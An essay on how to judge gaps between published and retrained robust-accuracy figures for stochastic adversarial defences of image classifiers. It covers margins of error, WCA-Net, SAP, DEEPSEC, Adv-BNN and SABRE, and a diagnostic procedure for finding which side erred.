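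Testing both models on the same images usually gives a smaller margin of error than testing them on separate samples, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 images, and one is right on 60 of these and the other on 40. The difference is 2 ± 2 points, whereas separate samples would give a margin of about 4.4 points. This comparison requires per-image results, which few papers publish, but a retrainer who has the original checkpoint can produce them.

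Extra noise draws reduce the error only partly. With average scoring and $R$ independent draws per image, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(V+\frac{W}{R}\Big),$$

where $V$ measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs between images, and $W$ is the average variance between draws for the same image. Take 1,000 images with $V=0.15$ and $W=0.10$. Going from one draw to 100 reduces the margin from ± 3.1 to ± 2.4 points, and further draws hardly help. More images would reduce both parts of the error.

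A ± from repeated tests on the same images does not account for differences between images. For example, the dropout network's ± 0.20 points with 100 draws measures only how much Däubener and Fischer's repeated tests varied. Even with 10,000 test images, the choice of images would add a margin of about one point.

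## A worked case: four stochastic defences retrained in 2022

When Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained four stochastic defences for their 2022 paper, PNI and L2P almost exactly matched their published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. WCA-Net scored about ten percentage points below its published figure, although the same four people had developed and published it a year earlier.

The table compares published and retrained robust accuracy. All the networks are versions of ResNet-18, and the perturbation limit is 8/255. The retrained figures come from ten-step PGD, except in the "PGD-100" row.

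| Defence and dataset | Published attack | Published | Retrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 49.42% | 49.4% | 0.0 |
| L2P, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 56.06% | 56.1% | 0.0 |
| SE-SNN, CIFAR-10 | no PGD figure | – | 39.8% | – |
| WCA-Net, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 10 steps | 71.4% | 61.7% | −9.7 |
| WCA-Net, CIFAR-10 | "PGD-100" | 71.2% | 58.6% | −12.6 |
| PNI, CIFAR-100 | PGD | about 22% | 22.2% | about 0 |
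| L2P, CIFAR-100 | PGD | about 26% | 26.1% | about 0 |
| WCA-Net, CIFAR-100 | PGD, 10 steps | 42.7% | 41.7% | −1.0 |

The published PNI figures also come from a retrained model. He et al. list no PGD score for ResNet-18, and their closest result is 49.1% for a ResNet-20 four times the usual width. The 49.42% comes from Jeddi et al., who trained PNI on ResNet-18 to compare it with L2P. They gave their CIFAR-100 results only as plots, so the values of 22% and 26% are approximate.

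WCA-Net's published figures come from the final version of its paper. *A Stochastic Neural Network for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Robustness* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier form of the defence. Its robust accuracy, 72.05%, was close to the final version's, but its clean accuracy was 84.40%, compared with 93.2% for the final version. Its loss had an extra term that rewarded noise, and the training program rescaled the final classifier's weights to a fixed length after every update.

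The final WCA-Net paper lists SE-SNN at 92.3% clean accuracy and 74.3% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10. The 2022 tests use stronger attacks, so their robust accuracy for SE-SNN can't be compared with the FGSM figure.

Sampling error can't explain WCA-Net's drop on CIFAR-10 if both tests used all 10,000 images. Even with two separate test sets of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be only about 1.3 points. The one-point difference on CIFAR-100 could easily be due to chance.

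### Breaking down the WCA-Net gap

Both papers include a test of WCA-Net with EoT switched off, which narrows down where the gap comes from.

| PGD with ten steps, CIFAR-10 | Original | Retrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without EoT | 75.1% | 72.0% | 3.1 |
| With EoT | 71.4% (50 draws) | 58.4% (16 draws) | 13.0 |
| Accuracy lost to EoT | 3.7 | 13.6 | |

The retrained figure of 58.4% is from a separate experiment in the 2022 paper, and differs from the 61.7% in its main results.

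The two WCA-Net models have similar robust accuracy against an attacker who uses one noise draw per step, but EoT reduces the retrained model's accuracy much more. The difference is smaller for PNI and L2P. When Jeddi and colleagues attacked them with 80 draws per step, PNI's robust accuracy was 0.8 points lower than without EoT and L2P's was 2.7 points lower. In the 2022 experiment, EoT with 16 draws lowered the retrained PNI model's accuracy by 1.5 points and the retrained L2P model's by 4.5.

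The number of draws can't have caused WCA-Net's fall in accuracy. The random error in an averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so it is about 1.8 times as large with 16 draws as with 50. This should have made the 2022 attack slightly weaker and raised accuracy.

Step size is a better candidate. In the original test, each step moved a colour value by a tenth of the limit, or 0.8 on the 0–255 scale, so ten steps add up to exactly the limit. If PGD starts from a random point and every step goes in the same direction, only half of the colour values reach the limit, and the average change across all values is three-quarters of the limit. The 2022 test used a step size of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the same scale. Ten steps of that size in one direction are enough to take every value to the limit from any starting point.

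There is some evidence that the original attack was weak. It left an undefended ResNet-18 with 3.9% accuracy, whereas Jeddi and colleagues reduced theirs to 0.1% with seven steps of 0.01. Larger steps help most when the gradient is reliable, because steps in random directions partly cancel out. This would be consistent with a small gap without EoT and a large one with it.

The CIFAR-100 results count against this explanation. The step size changed there too, but the retrained model's score fell by only one point. For the explanation to hold, either step size must matter much less on CIFAR-100, or the retrained CIFAR-100 model must be enough better than the original to offset most of the effect of the stronger attack. Both are possible, but I wouldn't attribute the whole CIFAR-10 gap to step size.

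The step size used in 2022 is also slightly uncertain. In the workshop version of the paper, Eustratiadis and colleagues also give 0.01, but their algorithm multiplies it by the limit, which the longer version doesn't do. Taken literally, this would make each step about 0.0003, and ten steps would cover only a tenth of the limit. Such a weak attack would be unlikely to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained defence like PNI to 49.4%, so a step size of 0.01 is more plausible. Anyone repeating the experiment can check the attack's public code, in a repository called wt-pgd.

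The retrained network may also have been noisier than the original, for example if it trained for more epochs. More noise makes the gradient from a single draw less reliable, so the attack without EoT is weaker. Averaging over draws then improves the gradient estimate more, which would again produce a small gap without EoT and a large one with it.

Other differences in training could matter, such as controlling the weights and noise with a fixed limit instead of a penalty. Adversarial training is a less likely cause, because Eustratiadis and colleagues tried two forms of it and still got 70.4% and 70.7%.

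### What the missing checkpoints would show

Let $R(m,a)$ be the robust accuracy of model $m$ under attack $a$. With $m_0$ and $a_0$ for the original model and attack, and $m_1$ and $a_1$ for those of 2022, the gap has two parts:

$$R(m_0,a_0)-R(m_1,a_1)=\underbrace{R(m_0,a_0)-R(m_0,a_1)}_{\text{change of attack}}+\underbrace{R(m_0,a_1)-R(m_1,a_1)}_{\text{change of model}}.$$

The total difference is 13.0 points in the tests with EoT. How much of it is due to the attack depends on $R(m_0,a_1)$, the original model's score under the 2022 attack, which is unknown. If that score were 60%, the attack would account for 11.4 points and the model for 1.6. If it were 70%, the attack would account for 1.4 points and the model for 11.6. The published figures are compatible with both, and measuring the score requires the original checkpoint.

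One could also run the original attack on the retrained checkpoint. The split might then be different, because a stronger attack can exploit a weakness that only one of the models has.

### Two meanings of "PGD-100"

The 12.6-point fall under "PGD-100" is even harder to interpret, because the name means PGD with 100 random restarts in the WCA-Net paper but apparently means PGD with 100 steps in the 2022 paper. The algorithm in the 2022 paper has a setting for the number of steps but none for restarts.

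The original result is itself puzzling. Going from one run to 100 restarts lowered WCA-Net's accuracy only from 71.4% to 71.2%. In another test, Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged the model's outputs over ten noise draws and accuracy fell to 68.8%, so the noise changes the answer for at least a few percent of images. If a single error in 100 attempts counted as a successful attack, most of those images would fail, and the score should be below 71.2%. The team probably used a more lenient rule, such as testing only the strongest of the 100 altered images.

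### Oddities in the retrained scores

The next table gives the retrained models' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under most of the attacks in the 2022 paper. "Smoothed PGD" averages over nearby images as well as noise draws. SI-NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are multi-step relatives of FGSM, and ZOO is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

| Attack | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA-Net |
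|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, main results | 49.4% | 56.1% | 39.8% | 61.7% |
| PGD-10 without EoT, separate test | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| PGD-10 with EoT, separate test | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| PGD-100 | 31.4% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 58.6% |
| Smoothed PGD-10 | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Smoothed PGD-100 | 13.7% | 18.2% | 12.5% | 37.6% |
| SI-NI-FGSM | 48.2% | 56.1% | 40.5% | 58.5% |
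| VMI-FGSM | 38.3% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| ZOO | 62.1% | 63.7% | 59.4% | 70.9% |

The main PGD-10 scores don't quite match either version of the separate test. If the main results used no EoT, the first two rows should agree, but they differ by 10.3 points for WCA-Net. If they did use EoT, the first and third rows should agree. Those rows agree to within 0.3 points for PNI and SE-SNN, but differ by 1.7 points for L2P and 3.3 for WCA-Net.

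Repeating a test of one model on 10,000 images would rarely change the score by 3.3 points. Such a difference would be less surprising if the separate test used about 1,000 images, or if the team retrained the models for it. The smoothed PGD-10 scores are identical in both sets of results.

The close match between the retrained and published scores of PNI and L2P is also unexpected. The 2022 team used ten PGD steps where Jeddi and colleagues used seven, which should lower the scores slightly. Even without that change, two exact matches would be unusual. If retrained scores varied around the published ones with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, each would match to the first decimal about 13% of the time, and both about 2% of the time.

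The matches could be coincidental, since retrained L2P also scored exactly 56.1% under SI-NI-FGSM and under a smoothed version of ZOO. The team may also have adjusted the training until the models reached their published scores, which is a reasonable way to check a copy. Or the PGD-10 column may contain the earlier published figures, which the WCA-Net paper had already listed for comparison. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

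L2P's fall from 56.1% to 20.5% under PGD-100 is the most striking result. This is well below the 43.9% that Jeddi and colleagues reported for ordinary adversarial training under seven steps. More steps would lower the 43.9% too, but probably not by much. When He and colleagues increased the number of attack steps on ResNet-18, the accuracy of both PNI and ordinary adversarial training stopped falling at about 40 steps. PNI was still ahead of ordinary adversarial training at 100 steps, whereas the retrained PNI scored only 31.4%.

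EoT may account for part of the difference. He and colleagues used many steps and Jeddi and colleagues used many draws, but neither team seems to have combined them. An attack that does both might remove most of the noise's protection and leave weights less robust than those from ordinary adversarial training. He and colleagues' tests with the noise switched off partly support this. In those tests, PNI was 7.7 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training on ResNet-20, but only 2.3 points less on the network four times as wide. L2P's shortfall of 23.4 points is much larger, so the retrained model may also have had a problem in its adversarial training.

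Clean accuracy would help to test that explanation, but the 2022 result tables don't include it. An attack shouldn't normally raise accuracy, so the attacked scores suggest that the retrained L2P had at least about 64% clean accuracy and the retrained WCA-Net at least 72%. The published figures are 85.3% and 93.2%, so either model could have lost 20 points of clean accuracy without any sign of it in the tables. For WCA-Net, a clean accuracy near 84% or 93% might also have suggested which version of the defence the team had retrained.

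The CIFAR-100 scores depend heavily on the network:

| Defence | ResNet-18, PGD-10 | ResNet-18, PGD-100 | ResNet-18, smoothed PGD-100 | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, PGD-100 | WRN-34-10, smoothed PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 22.2% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 31.3% |
| L2P | 26.1% | 18.4% | 10.3% | 45.3% | 40.0% | 29.5% |
| SE-SNN | 18.6% | 15.9% | 5.9% | 44.6% | 46.0% | 31.0% |
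| WCA-Net | 41.7% | 39.0% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 56.7% | 44.5% |

PNI, L2P and SE-SNN all have higher PGD-100 scores with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100 than with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and is normally harder. A larger network usually helps, but PNI's 38-point gain from ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-100 is very large. SE-SNN's score with WRN-34-10 also rises slightly when the attack takes more steps, although this could be chance.

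The workshop version contains the same scores for all four defences and the same warning about retraining, so these oddities aren't misprints in a single version.

### A warning in the original WCA-Net paper

The original WCA-Net paper contained a sign that 71.4% was too high. Besides PGD, Eustratiadis and colleagues ran the Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes small square patches of the image and needs no gradients. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at several attack limits.

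| Limit, in levels out of 255 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCA-Net, PGD with 100 restarts | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 56.4% | 28.2% |
| WCA-Net, Square Attack | 51.7% | 50.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 36.9% |
| No defence, PGD with 100 restarts | 45.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No defence, Square Attack | 32.9% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, the Square Attack left WCA-Net with 49.0% accuracy, 22 points less than PGD did. An attacker with full access to the model can also run the Square Attack, so a white-box attack that does worse has missed adversarial examples. PGD was the stronger attack on the undefended network at the same limit, as expected, so the reversal has something to do with the defence.

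In their own paper, Eustratiadis and colleagues checked WCA-Net for gradient obfuscation by testing whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones. Their black-box attack changes a few pixels by any amount. When it changed one pixel, WCA-Net was still 90.8% accurate, so it passed. The Square Attack is a closer comparison because it obeys the same limit as PGD, and WCA-Net would have failed the check with that attack.

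Another possible explanation, besides misleading gradients, is that some of the Square Attack's successes are chance errors. The attack queries the model many times, with new noise each time, as repeated PGD restarts do. The scores fit this explanation fairly well, since accuracy was already down to 51.7% at a limit of 1/255 and fell by less than three more points as the limit grew to 16/255. Testing the final images again with fresh noise would show how many of the errors were due to repeated draws.

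Whichever explanation is right, the retrained WCA-Net's lower score doesn't show that it was a worse model. Its 61.7% under PGD lies between the 71.4% and 49.0% that the original model scored under different attacks at the same limit.

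## Finding out whether the copy or the original claim is wrong

Researchers who have investigated gaps between retrained and published scores have found faulty copies, inflated original claims, and cases with both.

### A diagnostic procedure

The table lists the tests in the order a retrainer should run them, because a later test is hard to interpret if an earlier one has failed. For example, comparing attacks on a badly trained copy reveals little about the defence.

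| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run the authors' attack on their checkpoint | Matches the published figure | The test program works, so a lower score for the copy comes from training |
| | Doesn't match | The test program differs from theirs, or the published figure is wrong |
| Train with the prescribed settings and measure clean accuracy | Far from the published value | Something is missing from the copy |
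| | Matches | Very little, because robust accuracy can still differ |
| Inspect the noise scales | Near zero, or almost all in one layer | A mistake in training the noise |
| Switch the noise off | No score changes | The noise is too weak to matter, or was already off |
| | Robust accuracy falls | The noise has an effect, but perhaps only on the attack |
| Train the same network without the defence | Does just as well under the strongest attack | The defence adds nothing |
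| | Scores far below published baselines | The training program is at fault |
| Change one attack setting at a time | One change causes a large drop | The original attack was too weak in that respect |
| | No change explains the gap | The models themselves probably differ |
| Ask the authors | They supply a missing setting or checkpoint | Repeat the earlier tests with it |

Matching the published robust accuracy on the original checkpoint shows only that the original attack produces that figure. The attack may still be weak. One check is to raise the perturbation limit to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, which lets the attacker turn every image the same flat grey. A ten-class model should then be right about 10% of the time, so a much higher score means the attack is failing.

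It helps to switch the noise off separately for the attack and the test. Adversarial examples made on the noise-free network should normally be less effective against the noisy network than examples made by an attack that accounts for the noise. If they are more effective, the noise is probably spoiling the attack's gradients.

If no single change to the attack lowers the score, it is worth trying a few pairs of changes, such as more steps with a smaller step size, before concluding that the model explains the difference.

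Writing to the authors at the end lets the retrainer ask a precise question, such as whether they averaged predictions over several noise draws. If they have released neither code nor a checkpoint, it is better to write to them before training anything.

### Stochastic Activation Pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed a defence, SAP, that adds randomness to a network after training. Each time the network classifies an image, SAP makes $r$ random draws from the $m$ activations in a layer and sets every activation that no draw picks to zero. Larger activations are more likely to survive. The activation $h_j$ survives with probability

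$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^{r}, \qquad p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}.$$

SAP then divides each surviving activation by its $q_j$, which keeps the activation's average value the same. Dhillon and colleagues suggested setting $r = m$ and averaged the network's output over several passes.

Athalye and colleagues wrote their own version of SAP for their 2018 study and left out the averaging. This lowered the network's accuracy on clean images, so they doubled $r$ to $2m$ to restore it to the expected level of about 83%. Their attack, which averaged gradients over ten noise draws, then reduced SAP's accuracy to 0% at a limit of 0.031, and they concluded that the defence didn't work.

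The doubled setting made SAP much less random. In a wide layer, an activation of average size survives with probability $1-1/e$, or 63%, when $r=m$, and with probability $1-1/e^2$, or 86%, when $r=2m$. SAP adds variance to each activation equal to $(1-q_j)/q_j$ times the activation's square, so doubling $r$ cuts the added variance for an average activation by almost three-quarters.

One of the SAP developers and one of the attackers later corrected the mistake together in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). They restored the prescribed value of $r$ and averaged the output over 100 passes. The 2018 attack then no longer worked, pushing fewer than half of the images into the attacker's chosen wrong class even with more than 10,000 steps.

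At that point the evidence seemed to support the original SAP paper, but Dhillon and Carlini also made adversarial examples on the same network without SAP and tested them on the defended one. The defended network put these in the attacker's chosen class 70% of the time, so an attack that ignored the defence did better than one designed for it.

They therefore changed the attack to use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence when computing the output but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. Here the simpler function was the network without any dropped activations. The new attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

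The 2018 copy was therefore wrong, although the conclusion drawn from it, that SAP was not robust, was right. Anyone who corrected the copy and stopped there would have wrongly concluded that SAP was robust. Finding a mistake in a copy removes one piece of evidence against a defence, but the defence still has to withstand a better attack.

Dhillon and Carlini say that the changed setting should have revealed the error. With $r=m$, the copy's clean accuracy would have been too low, giving the team a reason to look for a missing step. Doubling $r$ hid the problem by making the clean accuracy match. Anyone who has to change a prescribed setting to reach the published clean accuracy should therefore treat the copy as faulty until they can explain why the change was needed.

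The 2018 copy also decided separately for each activation whether to keep it, which is faster than making a fixed number of draws, but this difference turned out to be harmless. Dhillon and Carlini kept the shortcut in their attack, tested the resulting images on the exact version of SAP, and found the same success rate. This kind of test takes little work and shows whether a simplification matters.

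### DEEPSEC

A benchmark built from new copies can spread mistakes across many defences. DEEPSEC (Ling et al., 2019), for example, was a platform with its own versions of many published attacks and defences. Carlini (2019) examined four of its attacks and one of its defences in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* and found at least one significant flaw in each.

FGSM is one of the easiest attacks to program. At a perturbation limit of 0.3, DEEPSEC's version fooled an MNIST model on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same model on 66%. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, and 66% is almost five standard deviations above it.

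The 6.8-point spread is suspicious. Standard FGSM has no random step, so repeating it on the same model and images should give the same result. Even a new sample of 1,000 images each time would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else in the program was probably random, such as a dropout layer that was still on.

In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini describes a useful way to separate a faulty attack from a faulty model. He copied DEEPSEC's trained weights into another software library and checked that both versions gave the same prediction, with the same confidence, on every image. He then attacked the new version with an established FGSM program and fed the altered images back into DEEPSEC's original model. The success rate was 61% in both places, so the model was equally vulnerable in DEEPSEC and the fault lay in DEEPSEC's attack. (The draft's figures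 differ a little from those in the final critique.)

DEEPSEC's version of PGD adversarial training differed from the method of Madry and colleagues in three ways. It trained on clean images as well as adversarial ones, used a smaller network, and ran for 20 epochs instead of 83. DEEPSEC then ranked a simpler form of adversarial training above this version, which contradicted earlier results. Carlini says the three differences may explain this ranking, but he didn't test them one at a time. Mixing in clean images is correct for PNI, which does so by design, but it isn't part of Madry and colleagues' method, so DEEPSEC tested a different method under the same name.

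DEEPSEC also made its adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested them on the defended ones. Carlini objected to this on the project's GitHub page, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). The repository's owner replied that the paper had explicitly considered attackers who don't know about the defence. The owner also said that nobody can prove an attack designed for a particular defence is the best possible, and that users who want such attacks can load most defended models into the platform.

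This is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, since an evaluator may choose to study weak attackers, but it doesn't justify general conclusions about how well the defences work. Carlini replied that DEEPSEC should state this restriction wherever it drew conclusions, because a conference speaker had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences resist white-box attacks. The exchange doesn't cover the errors in FGSM or adversarial training.

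Carlini advises anyone who rewrites an earlier method to compare the new version with an existing one. CleverHans, a public software library for adversarial examples, already had correct versions of the defence and all the attacks he examined. Running both versions on the same model would have exposed the FGSM error in minutes.

### Giving the copy its own baseline

A retrainer can sometimes reach a conclusion about a defence without matching its published robust accuracy. This requires training a second network in the same way but without the defence, then attacking both networks with a strong attack.

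*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) followed almost the whole diagnostic procedure. *Adv-BNN* (Liu et al., 2018) had combined adversarial training with random weights and reported better robustness than adversarial training alone. Zimmermann started from the released code and models and reproduced the reported results on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. He then made one change to the attack, averaging the gradient over several draws of the weights at each step. He also tuned the ordinary adversarially trained network, making it more robust than the original paper's baseline.

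| Model on STL-10 | Clean accuracy | Limit 0.035, one draw per step | Limit 0.035, averaged | Limit 0.07, one draw per step | Limit 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, tuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained with the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no noise to average over, so one score at each perturbation limit is enough. Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN loses its seven-point lead over that network at 0.035 and falls slightly behind it at 0.07. Zimmermann had first reproduced the published scores with the released models, so a bad copy can't explain the change.

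Some of the weakness came from training. Using the averaged attack during training raised Adv-BNN's accuracy at the larger limit from 8.6% to 13.4% (last row). Zimmermann doubts that Adv-BNN's remaining lead over ordinary training is significant, since tuning could explain it.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the same kind of comparison for PNI, but all the models are new. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without PNI. They also fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, on all 1,000 classes. The table shows results for PNI with one noise scale per layer.

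| Network and limit | Clean, no noise | Clean, PNI | PGD, no noise | PGD, PNI | PGD with EoT, PNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.90% | 83.16% | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.12% | 82.02% | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 71.61% | 73.50% | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.04% | 68.77% | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

With ResNet-50 at 2/255, PNI seems to add almost five points of robust accuracy under ordinary PGD, but with EoT it scores 2.7 points below the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues trained 16 PNI models, varying the position of the noise and the number of noise scales. Every model beat its baseline when attacked without EoT and fell below it when attacked with EoT.

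The evidence that PNI's advantage disappears is stronger than the evidence that PNI makes a network less robust. Popovic and colleagues restarted each attack five times, which can lower a noisy network's score through chance errors alone. This could explain part of the 2.7-point shortfall at 2/255. It wouldn't explain PNI's 7.6-point drop when they added EoT, because they used five restarts both with and without EoT. The 16 comparisons also share only four baseline models, so an unusually good baseline would affect several of them.

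The original case for PNI relied on a wide range of attacks. He and colleagues reported that it improved robustness against PGD, FGSM, another gradient attack called C&W, adversarial examples transferred from other models, and the black-box attack ZOO. According to Popovic and colleagues, PNI also passes the usual test for gradient obfuscation, which comes from Athalye and colleagues' 2018 paper and looks for five warning signs:

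- one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- attacks with no limit on the change don't succeed every time
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- raising the limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but later papers often treated their absence as proof. PNI probably passes these checks because its noise weakens different gradient attacks by similar amounts. At 2/255, adding EoT lowered its accuracy by 6.3 points under FGSM and 7.6 points under PGD. PGD was stronger than FGSM with and without EoT, so comparing the two revealed nothing unusual.

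The results of Popovic and colleagues don't show that He and colleagues misreported their CIFAR-10 scores. The new models used different data, larger networks and a faster form of adversarial training. EoT had lowered PNI's score by less than a point in Jeddi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. But the new results weaken the claim that PNI's noise makes networks more robust in general.

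### Errors in the original evaluation

Sometimes the retrainer can find the fault in the original paper's evaluation code. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined published claims that Bayesian neural networks resist adversarial examples without adversarial training. These networks learn a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single value for each, and usually average their predictions over several draws of the weights.

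Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. each reported very high robust accuracy on MNIST. Feng et al. found three problems in the public code.

The program applied the softmax function twice. Softmax converts a network's raw scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically because most networks output raw scores. A Bayesian network that averages its predictions already outputs probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax reduces a 100% confident prediction to 23%. The loss then ranges only from about 1.5 when the model is completely right to 2.5 when it is completely wrong, which weakens the attack.

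Many raw scores were also so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the unchanged network. The program also averaged the gradients from separate draws, whereas they recommend averaging the predictions first, then computing the loss and taking its gradient.

| Method for learning the weights | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
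|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

In the reported figures, both networks did slightly better against 40 steps of PGD than against one step of FGSM, which was already a warning sign. Feng and colleagues argue that the experiments in these papers don't support the theory, which concerns networks with unlimited data. They don't dispute the theory itself.

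They found other mistakes in a paper by Zhang and colleagues, which proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. The paper's attack used one random draw of the weights instead of the average prediction. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although the attacker could change each colour value by only 0.16, so every step pushed each value to one end of its permitted range. Correcting these problems and the double softmax reduced robust accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2%.

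Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks, and ordinary ones for comparison. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the Bayesian networks had 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy under PGD, and the ordinary network had 4.7%. This result supports their conclusion even if a reader doubts one of their corrections to the older code. The Bayesian networks were not adversarially trained, so the result provides little evidence about PNI or L2P.

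SABRE, a defence that cleans up images before an adversarially trained network classifies them, had a similar fault in its evaluation. Its developers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that their code used BPDA, which had made the attack on SAP work but here replaced usable gradients with poor ones. Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line, and SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

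SABRE's paper also contained results that no sound evaluation could produce. In one figure, the defence kept about 93% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image grey. The developers accepted this objection in theory, but replied that a given attack might not find such images. That is true, but it means the figure measured the weakness of the attack.

### Who has to prove what

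Athalye and colleagues argue that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas its developers would have to show that no attack can succeed. This puts most of the burden on the people who claim robustness. But the argument concerns attacks on the defence itself, so an attack on a copy counts against the original only if the copy is faithful.

Adversarial examples that fool the original paper's checkpoint are the best evidence against a published figure. Anyone with the checkpoint can confirm that each image is within the perturbation limit and count the errors on fresh noise draws, without trusting either side's training or attack code. If the evidence is a low score from a retrained model, readers have to trust both the training code and the attack code.

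Someone who retrains a defence and says the published figure is wrong should show that the copy uses the prescribed settings and reaches the published clean accuracy, and report a baseline trained with the same program. It is then fair to expect the authors to respond, because only they can supply the original weights. If they can't, their figure remains unconfirmed but not refuted.

The dispute over SABRE shows how much a checkpoint can matter. After the first attack, the developers added a rounding step that wasn't in their paper but that they said they had always intended. They couldn't provide a trained CIFAR-10 model for the new version, so Carlini trained one with their code and broke it. They replied that the fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10 and needed a different adjustment. Later in May 2024 they released further changes and a trained model that seemed to have 90% robust accuracy.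 Carlini reduced this to 0% the same day by leaving out a rounding operation during the attack and restoring it for the test. Because he attacked the developers' own model, his training could not explain the result.

The standard of proof should also depend on the decision. Someone choosing a defence for real use can reasonably reject one after a single poor result from a careful copy, since relying on a broken defence is usually worse than passing over a good one. A researcher who publishes a refutation needs stronger evidence. The faulty attack on SAP went uncorrected for two years, and could have led others to abandon a working defence if SAP had been robust.

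The same team produced both the published and the retrained figures for WCA-Net, so it is best placed to explain the gap, ideally by releasing both checkpoints.

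## Comparing defences whose figures come from different training runs

Most papers that propose a defence include a table comparing it with earlier ones. Retraining every earlier defence takes a lot of work, so researchers often copy some of the figures from earlier papers. A single column can then contain scores from several labs, which trained and attacked their models in different ways.

### How scores travel from paper to paper

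In 2019, He and colleagues tested PNI on seven small ResNets. In 2020, Jeddi and colleagues reprinted all seven sets of scores and added one network, ResNet-18, for which they trained PNI themselves. In 2021, Eustratiadis and colleagues took the ResNet-18 scores for PNI (49.4%) and L2P (56.1%) from the 2020 paper and compared them with WCA-Net's 71.4%.

Jeddi and colleagues seem to have copied some baselines too. Their scores for undefended and ordinary adversarially trained versions of ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 match the PNI paper's in all 12 cases. L2P's gains of 12.0 and 14.7 points over ordinary adversarial training on these networks are therefore differences between models from two labs. Jeddi and colleagues also trained L2P for longer, at 350 epochs, while the plot of PNI's training in the 2019 paper covers only 160.

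A copied score also depends on the original lab's attack. Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged over 50 noise draws per step when they attacked WCA-Net, but the scores they copied came from attacks without averaging. Jeddi and colleagues had also published a score of 53.3% for L2P under an averaged attack. With that figure, WCA-Net's lead would have been 18 points instead of 15.

Another test used an attack that changes only a few pixels. It ran for up to 1,000 search iterations against WCA-Net, compared with 75 for the copied scores. Eustratiadis and colleagues had found that with 75 iterations, the attack got weaker when it was allowed to change more pixels. Both differences put WCA-Net at a disadvantage. The smaller PGD step size used against WCA-Net probably had the opposite effect, so the net bias is hard to judge.

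Copied figures can also include doubtful measurements. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model err by a chosen margin $\kappa$, without a fixed limit on its size. He and colleagues point out that such an attack should normally succeed on every image, so they report how large the changes had to be. Jeddi and colleagues instead report accuracy, which for L2P was 83.6% with $\kappa=0$, almost the same as its clean accuracy.

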